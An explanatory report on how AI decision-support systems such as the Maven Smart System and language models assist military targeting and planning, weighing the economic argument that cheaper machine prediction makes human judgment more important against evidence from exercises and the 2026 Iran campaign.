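# Human judgment and machine prediction in military decisions

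## What does AI do in a military decision today?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to help people decide. Programs mark vehicles in drone video, combine reports from many sensors on one map, rank possible targets, propose ways of attacking them and draft the paperwork. Such programs are called decision-support systems. They give a person information, rankings or recommendations, which the person may accept or reject. The United States used one, the Maven Smart System, to help choose targets in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Officers reportedly reviewed every target before the order to strike went out. The errors such a review can catch depend on which parts of the decision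 the software had already handled.

### The parts of a decision

Economists who study AI commonly divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. In a hypothetical example, a drone films a long vehicle parked under trees beside a road, in an area where the enemy is thought to hide missile launchers.

Operational data are the records, images and reports that people feed to a system in use. They include the video, the map of the area, last year's satellite photographs, intercepted radio calls and the list of places that pilots must not hit. These data can be wrong or out of date even when the software works perfectly.

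Prediction means using data to fill in missing information, about the present as well as the future. For example, if nobody has looked inside a vehicle, software might predict what it is, giving an 84% chance that it is a missile launcher, 11% that it is a fuel truck and 4% that it is a bus.

Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. Two commanders may see the same prediction, an 84% chance that a vehicle is a launcher, and reach different decisions. One may hold that hitting a civilian truck would be nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape, which justifies a strike only if the chance of a launcher is above 90%. The other, who expects the launcher to fire on a city within minutes, may consider the two mistakes equally bad, which justifies a strike at anything above 50%. The law of war limits what either of them may choose. Some economists argue from this that cheaper prediction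 makes human judgment more valuable, because the two are complements.

The next step is action. The commander can order a strike, wait, or send a second drone. The cautious commander would probably send the drone, and the new data it brings back would start the sequence again.

### Where the 84% comes from

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture, or part of one, to one of a fixed set of categories. It takes in the picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. It multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using a large set of adjustable values called weights, to produce one score for each category. The softmax formula then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The share of category $i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is its score. Scores of 4 for a launcher, 2 for a fuel truck and 1 for a bus give the 84,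 11 and 4% above. The weights come from training data, which consists of thousands or millions of pictures that people have labelled. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the correct label usually gets the highest score. The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* reports that the US military's set has at least 4 million labelled images.

So the 84% is the result of arithmetic on one picture, with weights fitted to other pictures. If the vehicle is really a crane, and the model has no category for cranes, the shares still add up to one and a wrong label still wins. Snow, a new camera or a good decoy can have a similar effect. The name for this is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Nor does the formula guarantee calibration, which is agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. In a well-calibrated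 system, about 84 of every 100 vehicles that score 84% turn out to be launchers. (The word also applies to people: a user's trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's record.)

Even a classifier that seems accurate can also produce mostly false alarms when the base rate is low, meaning that its target is rare among everything it examines. Suppose a drone fleet films 10,000 vehicles, 10 of which are launchers, and the classifier flags 90% of launchers and 1% of everything else. It will flag 9 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so a flagged vehicle has roughly an 8% chance of being a launcher.

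A language model, the kind of program behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of writing, then from further training that rewards useful answers. If an officer asks for a summary of forty reports about the road in the example, and one report wrongly places a missile unit there, the summary may well repeat the error. The model can also add a detail that is in none of the reports because such details often appear in similar text. Developers reduce the problem by having the model look up documents and cite them, but someone still has to check the citations. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note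 in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors now often take the form of plausible falsehoods, which are less likely than an obvious breakdown to put the user on guard.

### Five kinds of help

Recognising objects in images came first. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never watched. The volume of imagery has grown since. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Classifiers can count vehicles and flag unusual ones, and an analyst then confirms or corrects the labels.

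AI also helps combine data from different sources. A radar return, a radio intercept and a satellite photograph of the same spot may arrive in different formats from different systems, and analysts used to carry printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the US programme, said that people spent about 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. Combining data also involves prediction, because someone or something has to infer that the radar return and the radio call came from the same vehicle.

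Judgment starts to enter the software when it ranks targets. Klare describes commanders generating lists of radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes and senior commanders, and ordering them by strategic importance. A photograph can't show how important a radar station is, so someone has to choose the criteria or accept ones that a model proposed. An officer who works down the list from the top accepts those criteria along with the predictions.

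Software can also propose a course of action, including which unit should attack, from what direction and with which munition. The proposal is partly a calculation of distance, fuel and time to strike, and partly a guess about how the enemy will respond. The remaining kind of help, summarising and drafting with language models, extends far beyond combat. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes Pentagon staff using it for the annual reports that Congress requires.

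### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from setting objectives and finding a target through checking, approval and attack to assessing the result. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* sets out the planning part, following an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

1. A commander asks for options in a particular situation.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools.
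3. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches targets with the munitions available.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. Planning staff turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units that will attack.

After the attack, analysts assess the damage, and their assessment is used to draw up the next list of targets. Klare reports that Maven can review damage reports and produce that list within minutes.

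People give approval at several points. In the second step, analysts validate the labels that classifiers put on images. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, and officers review the targets before a strike order. A lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision. But an officer who approves a target late in the cycle usually works from the database that the intelligence staff built. If an entry there is stale, reading the screen carefully won't reveal it, and someone has to check newer imagery. By the Pentagon's preliminary account, nobody caught a stale entry before the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The school had once been part of a military base.

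A reviewer may also rely on the machine too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues separate errors of commission, in which a user acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a user fails to act because the machine raised no alert. In the drone example, a commander makes an error of commission by bombing the fuel truck and an error of omission by driving a convoy past a launcher that the software did not flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more likely to be right than the alternative.

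### The Maven Smart System

Maven is the US military's main platform for combining intelligence and for recommending and managing targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video automatically. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over and built the present platform. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget.

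Maven's inputs include satellite and drone imagery, radar, electronic communications and the military's own intelligence databases. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen considerably. Maven shows the user a map and puts a yellow box around any possible target that a classifier finds in live video. The user can select the box, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

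Military use of language models is more recent. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS lists several tools built on language models: one for answering questions about uploaded documents, one for building interactive assistants, and one for handling requests to share intelligence with allies. A former technology chief of the programme said that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of classifier detections.

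It is less clear how close this brings a language model to choosing targets. Klare writes that the merger with Claude gave users enhanced targeting options, including the ranked lists. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. It also notes that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model. Both accounts may be true, since an officer could ask for a ranked list in plain English while other software does the ranking. Public sources don't make clear how the work was divided in Iran.

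By October 2026 the Pentagon had replaced Claude with other models for intelligence analysis in Maven, according to a BBC report published in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had refused a Pentagon demand to permit "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

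### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Maven counts as decision support because a person picks the target and orders the strike. The distinction depends on whether a person or the machine selects the target, not on how much judgment people exercise. A commander using Maven can go from a detection to a strike by clicking on a screen, and a commander who clicks on every yellow box would be exercising very little judgment. People who set tight limits on where, when and against what an autonomous weapon may fire, however, have exercised a good deal of judgment in advance.

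### How many people use these tools

By September 2026 every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare) used Maven, and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, but this relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Marine Corps widened its licences from 1 October 2026 and requires its units to file situation reports through an app inside Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* news page.

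Far more people use general-purpose language models. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and later added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools that December and 1.5 million by June 2026. That is about 43% of the workforce, which Rogelberg puts at about 3.5 million. In September, a senior official said the portal had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Much of the use that officials describe is paperwork, and these figures don't show how many people use the tools to plan or approve attacks.

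Other armed forces have comparable systems. Kahn and colleagues write that Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield sensor data and derive recommendations from it. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built ChatBIT, a language model for military intelligence work, on a model openly released by the American company Meta.

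## Does cheaper prediction make human judgment more important?

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist now at Georgia Tech, have argued since 2020 that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more important. In *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022), they argue that AI will make people more important in war because it supplies only one part of a decision and raises the value of the other parts. The US Army now publishes similar views. *Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026) opens by stating that decision advantage will not come from replacing military judgment with faster computation. A note under that passage discloses that AI helped write it. The claim about judgment is imprecise, since judgment could matter more while the officer at the screen exercises less of it.

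### The argument from complements

Goldfarb and Lindsay start from an idea in the economics of technology, that when a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it. Cheap bread raises the demand for butter, and cars created work for road builders and mechanics. Machine learning has lowered the cost of prediction, so organisations will make many more predictions. Each one requires data and someone to decide what the possible outcomes are worth.

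People can sometimes supply that judgment in advance, as Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier version of the argument. If a medical diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, a developer can write the treatment into the software, and one judgment then covers thousands of patients. This tends to concentrate power at the top of an organisation. With diabetes and depression, the right treatment varies with the patient, so a doctor has to judge each case, and power moves outward to the people who see the patients.

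The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, the pair's own plain-language account, attributes the success of firms such as Amazon and FedEx to their investment in data and their deliberate choices about what to predict. Armies, by contrast, fight rarely, against people who hide and lie, and often disagree among themselves about what they are fighting for. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, checked war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had listed as favourable to machine learning, and found that it did badly on nearly all of them. Every war has features that no earlier war had, so examples with known outcomes are scarce. Goals are vague and contested, and military organisations fall back on measuring their own performance. Tolerance for error is the easiest condition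 to meet, though not in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. Another condition is that the thing to be learned should not change quickly, and Lindsay notes the irony that if AI speeds up war, it undermines this condition for its own success.

Some of the eight conditions are out of date. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought machine learning was unsuited to tasks that require long chains of reasoning or background knowledge, but current language models handle both. Better models still don't supply missing data or settle disagreements over war aims. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting. But he doubts that it will prevent strategic surprise, because the necessary data are often missing, corrupted, classified or faked by the enemy.

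### Which tasks suit machines

In their 2020 version, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how clearly people can define what they want.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work as a team (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

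Software can do most of the work of forecasting an army's demand for truck tyres, because the army has years of records and simply wants to have enough tyres. By contrast, there are few comparable cases to guide a decision about whether to start a war or what terms to accept to end one, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the answer.

The other two cells are harder to manage. Intelligence staff have more sensor data than they can read, but what counts as relevant shifts with the mission, so they have to keep guiding the software and checking its output. A clear goal makes automation tempting even when the data are poor. An autonomous weapon ordered to destroy launchers that it can't reliably recognise may fire on civilians or its own side.

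Tasks can also move from one cell to another unnoticed. A target database can look like plentiful data even after some of its entries have gone out of date, as the entry for the school in Minab had. The classification is therefore more useful to someone deciding which jobs to automate than to an officer deciding whether to trust a particular entry.

### Two forecasts

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies that rely on AI to become more complex, because someone has to choose what to predict, check the data, repair the software and reconcile the views of all the units that now share it. Much of this work will fall to junior people. The Marine general Charles Krulak wrote in 1999 of the "strategic corporal", whose actions on one street can have political consequences for a whole campaign. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this corporal will also need to be a talented hacker. They worry that when judgment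 is spread so widely, "everyone is responsible, and no one is". They predict more delay and confusion, whereas many others predict faster and more decisive wars.

The evidence so far is mixed. Maven made targeting simpler for its users, and the pace of the US strikes on Iran doesn't suggest delay. But people have to keep all of Maven's many data sources accurate. The forecast is mainly about whether wars as a whole are quick or decisive, and fast strikes don't show that this one was.

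The other forecast is that enemies will attack the data and judgment an AI-equipped army depends on. They can poison data, spread disinformation or adopt tactics that are absent from the training data. They can also make the decision harder without affecting the prediction. If an enemy parks a launcher beside a hospital, a classifier may still identify it correctly, but the commander faces a much worse choice. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) cites evidence that militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians, which is at least consistent with enemies changing how they fight when they can't win on the current terms. However, that evidence concerns remote killing in general, so it supports few conclusions about AI in particular.

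### The strike threshold

The thresholds of 50% and 90% in the drone example come from a standard formula in decision theory. Suppose that a wrongful strike has cost $C$, a missed target has cost $M$, and a correct decision costs nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is military. A commander who strikes has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, and one who holds fire has an expected cost of $pM$. Striking is the better choice when $(1-p)C < pM$, which rearranges to

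$$p > \frac{C}{C+M}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad ($C = M$), the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 0.99. Suppose the software estimates $p$ at 0.95. A commander who considers the mistakes equally bad should strike, while one who considers a wrongful strike 99 times as bad should hold fire. At this probability, the decision changes when $C$ is 19 times $M$, and a commander can't determine from drone video, however much there is, whether the right ratio is 10 or 30.

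The formula also shows where Goldfarb and Lindsay's thesis weakens. Both commanders strike if $p$ rises to 0.995, and both hold fire if it falls to 0.3. Very good predictions are mostly close to 0 or 1, where commanders with very different values make the same choice, so better prediction can make judgment matter less in any single case. Judgment may still matter more overall, because cheap prediction creates many more cases to decide. In an economics paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb themselves limit the theory, finding that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult. They also find that in complex environments, the effect on judgment depends a great deal on whether better prediction makes automated decisions possible.

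This assumes that $p$ is well calibrated and already accounts for the base rate. If the software is overconfident, commanders may strike when, by their own values, they should not.

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung, propose that commanders write their values down as numbers. They divide a decision into four steps: listing the alternatives, listing the possible results of each, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each result is worth. Machines would lead on the first three, and people would do the fourth. In their example, a commander assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Destroying one carrier without loss and destroying two carriers but losing two jets both come to 1,000 points, so she should be indifferent between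 them. If she strongly prefers one, her numbers are wrong and she needs to change them.

DeWees and colleagues would let commanders enter such values in advance, so that systems can act at machine speed when necessary. Every decision would still depend on human judgment, but a commander may exercise that judgment only once, days before the strike and without having seen the target.

### Waiting, law and changing goals

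A formula that weighs only the two possible mistakes leaves out the option to look again. Suppose a second drone could settle the question for certain, but with some delay and some risk that the launcher fires first. At $p = 0.95$, the commander who considers the mistakes equally bad would otherwise strike, with an expected loss of $0.05M$, so a second look is worth at most that much. The commander with the 0.99 threshold would otherwise hold fire, with an expected loss of $0.95M$, and should accept up to 19 times as much delay and risk to find out. A real second look is imperfect and worth less to both. Software that offers only "approve" and "reject" can hide the option of a second look, which the cautious commander ought to take.

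Legal duties don't fit the formula either, because it weighs every harm against other harms. If a commander cared so little about wrongful strikes that he set $C$ at one ninety-ninth of $M$, the threshold would be 0.01, and the formula would let him bomb anything with a 2% chance of being a launcher. The law of war does not allow this, however the commander values the outcomes. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If they doubt whether a house or school is in military use, they must presume that it is not.

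Even when a target is lawful and its identity is certain, deciding whether to attack can still require judgment. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) uses the "naked soldier" cases familiar in military ethics, in which an enemy combatant is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A classifier may correctly identify the soldier as a combatant, but people disagree about whether to shoot. Designers can't train a targeting system on every circumstance that might make a decent person hesitate.

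Goals also change during an operation. A commander may rate a missed launcher as a disaster in the morning, when it threatens a city, and as a minor loss in the afternoon, when a ceasefire is near and a wrongful strike could wreck it. The probability on the screen stays the same all day, so if somebody fixed the ratio of $C$ to $M$ in the software at dawn, a person has to notice that it is out of date. Goldfarb and Lindsay similarly argue that data can lose their relevance when the mission changes, and they leave it to people to notice when this happens.

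### Values inside the software

In real systems, the division between the machine, which supplies $p$, and the commander, who supplies $C$ and $M$, is less clear than described so far. Before a classifier can estimate the chance that a vehicle is military, someone has to decide what counts as military, including whether a fuel truck that supplies both an army and a town does. During training, engineers also decide how heavily to penalise a missed launcher compared with a false alarm. Someone then chooses the score at which a box appears on the map, perhaps to reduce clutter. If that cutoff is 0.8 and officers strike whatever has a box, the choice of cutoff has set the harm of a wrongful strike at four times the harm of a missed target.

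Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, makes this objection most strongly. Writing about Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, he argues that people can all too easily adjust the thresholds in targeting algorithms to serve debatable ends. He finds that people who do intervene appear to widen the category of targets when they should be questioning it. He regards the "human in the loop" as an alibi that makes automated killing look supervised, and he cites Goldfarb and Lindsay for the opposite view.

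The objection is partly consistent with Goldfarb and Lindsay's position. If officials widened the category of targets by lowering a threshold, then human judgment determined who died, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect. They leave open who makes the judgments behind any AI system, and when. The objection is stronger against a conclusion that readers may draw from their work, that judgment stays with the officer who approves the strike. That officer may be applying values that an engineer, a contractor or a senior commander chose months earlier, and may not know what those values are. Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025), in *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection to which Lindsay contributed, similarly warn that decision-support algorithms redistribute responsibility in unforeseen ways.

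Separating prediction from judgment helps in analysing a decision, but it is a poor description of who does what. An investigator can still use it to ask who defined the labels, who set the cutoff, and whether the commander could see or change either.

### Learning a commander's values from past choices

Another objection is that machines could learn the judgment too. A commander who struck at a probability of 0.93 and held fire at 0.88 has revealed a threshold between the two, which implies a ratio of $C$ to $M$ between about 7 and 13. With a few hundred such choices, software could narrow the range and apply the result to new cases. DeWees and colleagues propose a modest version, in which developers present commanders with realistic hypothetical choices to help the commanders refine their values.

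Judgment is hard to learn from past choices because choices reflect beliefs as well as values. A commander who held fire at a classifier score of 0.95 may have cared strongly about civilians or may have distrusted the classifier. A model trained on past approvals would also learn from those that a tired officer gave with little scrutiny. Learning someone's judgment is a form of prediction from data, so it suffers from the same shortage of comparable cases that makes other predictions in war unreliable.

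Wood and Rebera's more basic reply is that people respond to situations in ways that nobody can codify. If anyone could, they argue, engineers would probably have put the rules into software already. This doesn't show that machines can't learn such responses, because classifiers learned to recognise faces from examples even though nobody has written down complete rules for doing so.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, bases the case for human judgment on caring rather than skill. He writes that judgment remains as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age because computers, in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, "don't give a damn". This is out of date as a claim about what software can produce, since language models readily recommend courses of action, including in simulated crises, and can give reasons for them. But Lindsay is right that a machine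 has nothing at stake. A program that correctly predicts what a general would choose can't be held responsible for the choice afterwards, and the general may since have changed his mind.

### How good is human judgment?

None of this shows that people judge well. Goldfarb and Lindsay admit that judgment is hard, especially when lives depend on it. DeWees and colleagues list flaws such as overconfidence, attachment to sunk costs, and accepting different risks depending on how a choice is worded. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* attributes Russia's misjudgments about Ukraine in 2022 more to its leaders' insularity than to bad data or analysis. Mistakes like these do more harm if judgment has become more important.

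Research outside the military gives some support to relying on people less. *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, a blog post that collects such findings, quotes the result that experts do better when they can consult a statistical model, but the model alone does better still. This evidence is mostly about predictions that someone can later check. It gives commanders a good reason not to replace a tested estimate of 0.95 with a hunch, but it can't show that a model has better values. The post also relays advice to track how often human overrides beat the algorithm. Armies would find this difficult because they often don't learn what was inside a vehicle they decided not to hit.

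Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a finite resource, a limit that the economic argument tends to overlook. Fatigue, stress and overload deplete it, and rest restores it. They recommend that commanders by default avoid opaque systems, meaning those whose users can't follow how inputs lead to outputs. A commander should consider one only if she expects to run out of judgment without it and has no better alternative, such as a more predictable system or a capable subordinate. In their example, a commander can cope with the enemy's present build-up but not with a second front or sabotage in her rear. If either happens, she might let software sort the surveillance data, or let it shoot down incoming missiles by itself, and save her attention for other decisions.

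If the supply of judgment is limited, easier prediction can leave less of it for each decision. The strikes on Iran averaged about 340 targets a day. If ten officers each spent ten hours a day reviewing targets, they would have about 18 minutes for each one. If better software found ten times as many, they would have less than two minutes. Judgment would then be more valuable in the economist's sense, but each target would get less of it. Goldfarb and Lindsay propose having more and better-educated people, which takes years.

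Wood and Rebera's own test for whether a commander delegated too much is less convincing. They imagine a "judgment meter" that runs from 100 down to 0, and suggest that a commander who delegated tasks to an opaque system should end the day close to 0, since otherwise she didn't need to delegate. The test is meant to keep people from losing their skills through disuse. But no such meter exists, so the commander has to judge her own fatigue, and if she is near 0 she has almost no capacity left to handle an emergency that night. In response to a related worry, Wood and Rebera make superiors responsible for taking decisions away from subordinates who are unfit to make them. A superior who does this for many subordinates during a fast campaign also uses up their own limited capacity for judgment.

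## Where has AI made military decisions faster or better?

The simplest argument for AI is that it saves some of commanders' limited attention. Public evidence supports this fairly well, since the same targeting or planning work has taken fewer people or less time with AI. Evidence that AI also makes decisions more accurate is scarcer and comes mainly from simulations. Outcomes in war are even harder to attribute to software because so much else affects them. Speed can also increase without accuracy improving, and a staff that picks targets twice as fast with the same error rate will make twice as many errors a day.

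### The 18th Airborne Corps

The best-known result is a reduction in the staff needed for targeting. The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, helped develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

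In the exercises, soldiers used Maven for the whole process, from finding possible targets to firing at practice targets. Much of the saving probably comes from automating the handovers between people and systems, which require little judgment and can be automated without much AI.

The comparison is loose, partly because the 2003 cell worked in a real war and the corps was shooting at practice targets. Probasco interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors but left out operational details because Maven is in use, so outsiders can't tell whether "performance" means targets per day, minutes per target or the share of targets that were correct. How accurately Maven recognises objects is a separate question. The figure of 20 people covers only the targeting cell. At least 21 companies helped build the software, and soldiers had to notice when a change in the weather made an algorithm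 perform worse and work with the developers to improve it. Kahn and colleagues cite the result as a hundredfold cut in the time needed for accurate targeting, but the hundredfold difference in Probasco's comparison is in the number of staff.

Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target. In a cell of 20 people, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be enough to check a label against a picture, but not to find out whether the picture is out of date.

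### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more detail about planning. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Each of the 2025 experiments covered one step of an air battle manager's job.

In an Air Force DASH sprint in April 2025, four companies and a team of military programmers tested software with US and Canadian battle managers. The software had to work out which responses to something on the battlefield, such as attack, rescue or resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable. The battle managers went through one simulated battle with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management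 decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell to a seventh. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, with a similar error rate. Practice from the first battle may explain a little of the gain in speed, but hardly a sevenfold one.

The second experiment, that summer, tested software that matches aircraft and weapons to targets. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That made the software about 400 times as fast per plan. But Major General Robert Claude said that not all of its plans would work. He gave the example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of a plan that used a weapon with an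 infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer could easily miss that mistake, because the weapon would suit the target on a clear day.

The U.S. Air Force's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, sounds more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also contained many mistakes.

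Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of every 300 would be unworkable, and no staff has time to read all 300. Either the software ranks them by criteria that someone has to choose, or officers look at a few and hope those are good. If an officer spends two minutes checking each of ten plans, that takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the human staff took to write three, so the officer has more options but hasn't saved any time.

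### Better plans than people's, in one test

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the strongest evidence on quality. Six companies and the in-house team built tools to generate whole courses of action, including supporting forces such as refuelling aircraft and jamming. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Evaluators judged whether each plan was "viable and tactically valid". Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans passed, compared with 48% of the human plans. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, while the software took less than one.

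Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including the commander's intentions and tables of how well missiles and jammers worked. Unlike the best software, people forgot or misremembered some of this under stress. But the company behind the winning tool had first cleaned up all the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form the tool could use.

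The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% describes human performance in general. The best of several tools will look good partly by luck, especially if the test was small, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of plans or the other tools' scores. A fairer comparison would pick the best tool on one set of problems and test it on another, against experienced planners as well as junior ones. Still, the 49-point gap is large, and luck probably accounts for only part of it.

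The third experiment mostly left out weather, which had led the software to make errors in the summer. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so organisers introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether developers had fixed the kind of error that Claude described. None of the tools was ready for operational use. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said some of the plans were "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from.

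*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes a US Army test in which one team of eight majors and lieutenant colonels planned by hand and another team of eight used software. The experimenters found no sign that the software encouraged formulaic planning, an older worry about such tools, and thought it might encourage unusual plans by making them quick to explore. With only one team using each method, the test could easily have missed an effect.

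### Joining the steps together

Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan. In May 2026 the service ran a larger experiment, MASH, that joined three steps using tools from different companies. The first tool proposed what to do about a target, the second ranked the aircraft, weapons or other means of doing it, and the third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). This is one officer's account, and it covers only speed. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but early trends resembled the previous results.

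The operators also evaluated the software, telling the developers behind them what to change. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes the laboratory's lead for the experiment as saying that the number and quality of plans rose remarkably in the second week. By then the software had improved and the operators had a week's experience with it, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

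Joining steps makes accuracy more important. Suppose each step is right 97% of the time, errors at different steps are independent, and nobody corrects them along the way. The chance that every step is right is then $0.97^3 \approx 0.91$ for three steps and $0.97^{13} \approx 0.67$ for all thirteen. Checks between steps would catch some errors but slow the process. The published accounts of MASH don't include how often plans from the joined-up tools were valid.

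The latest DASH experiment introduced harder scenarios, including rules of engagement that changed during play. Software made real-time comparisons of runs with and without the new tools, so companies and operators could see the effects immediately. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley says decisions were faster but gives no accuracy figures. The third experiment remains the main public evidence on the quality of machine-made plans.

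### The tempo of the Iran campaign

CSIS writes that in the war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. It also cites an unnamed official's estimate that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models increased the speed a further fivefold. CSIS gives no comparable campaign fought without the software to check either estimate against.

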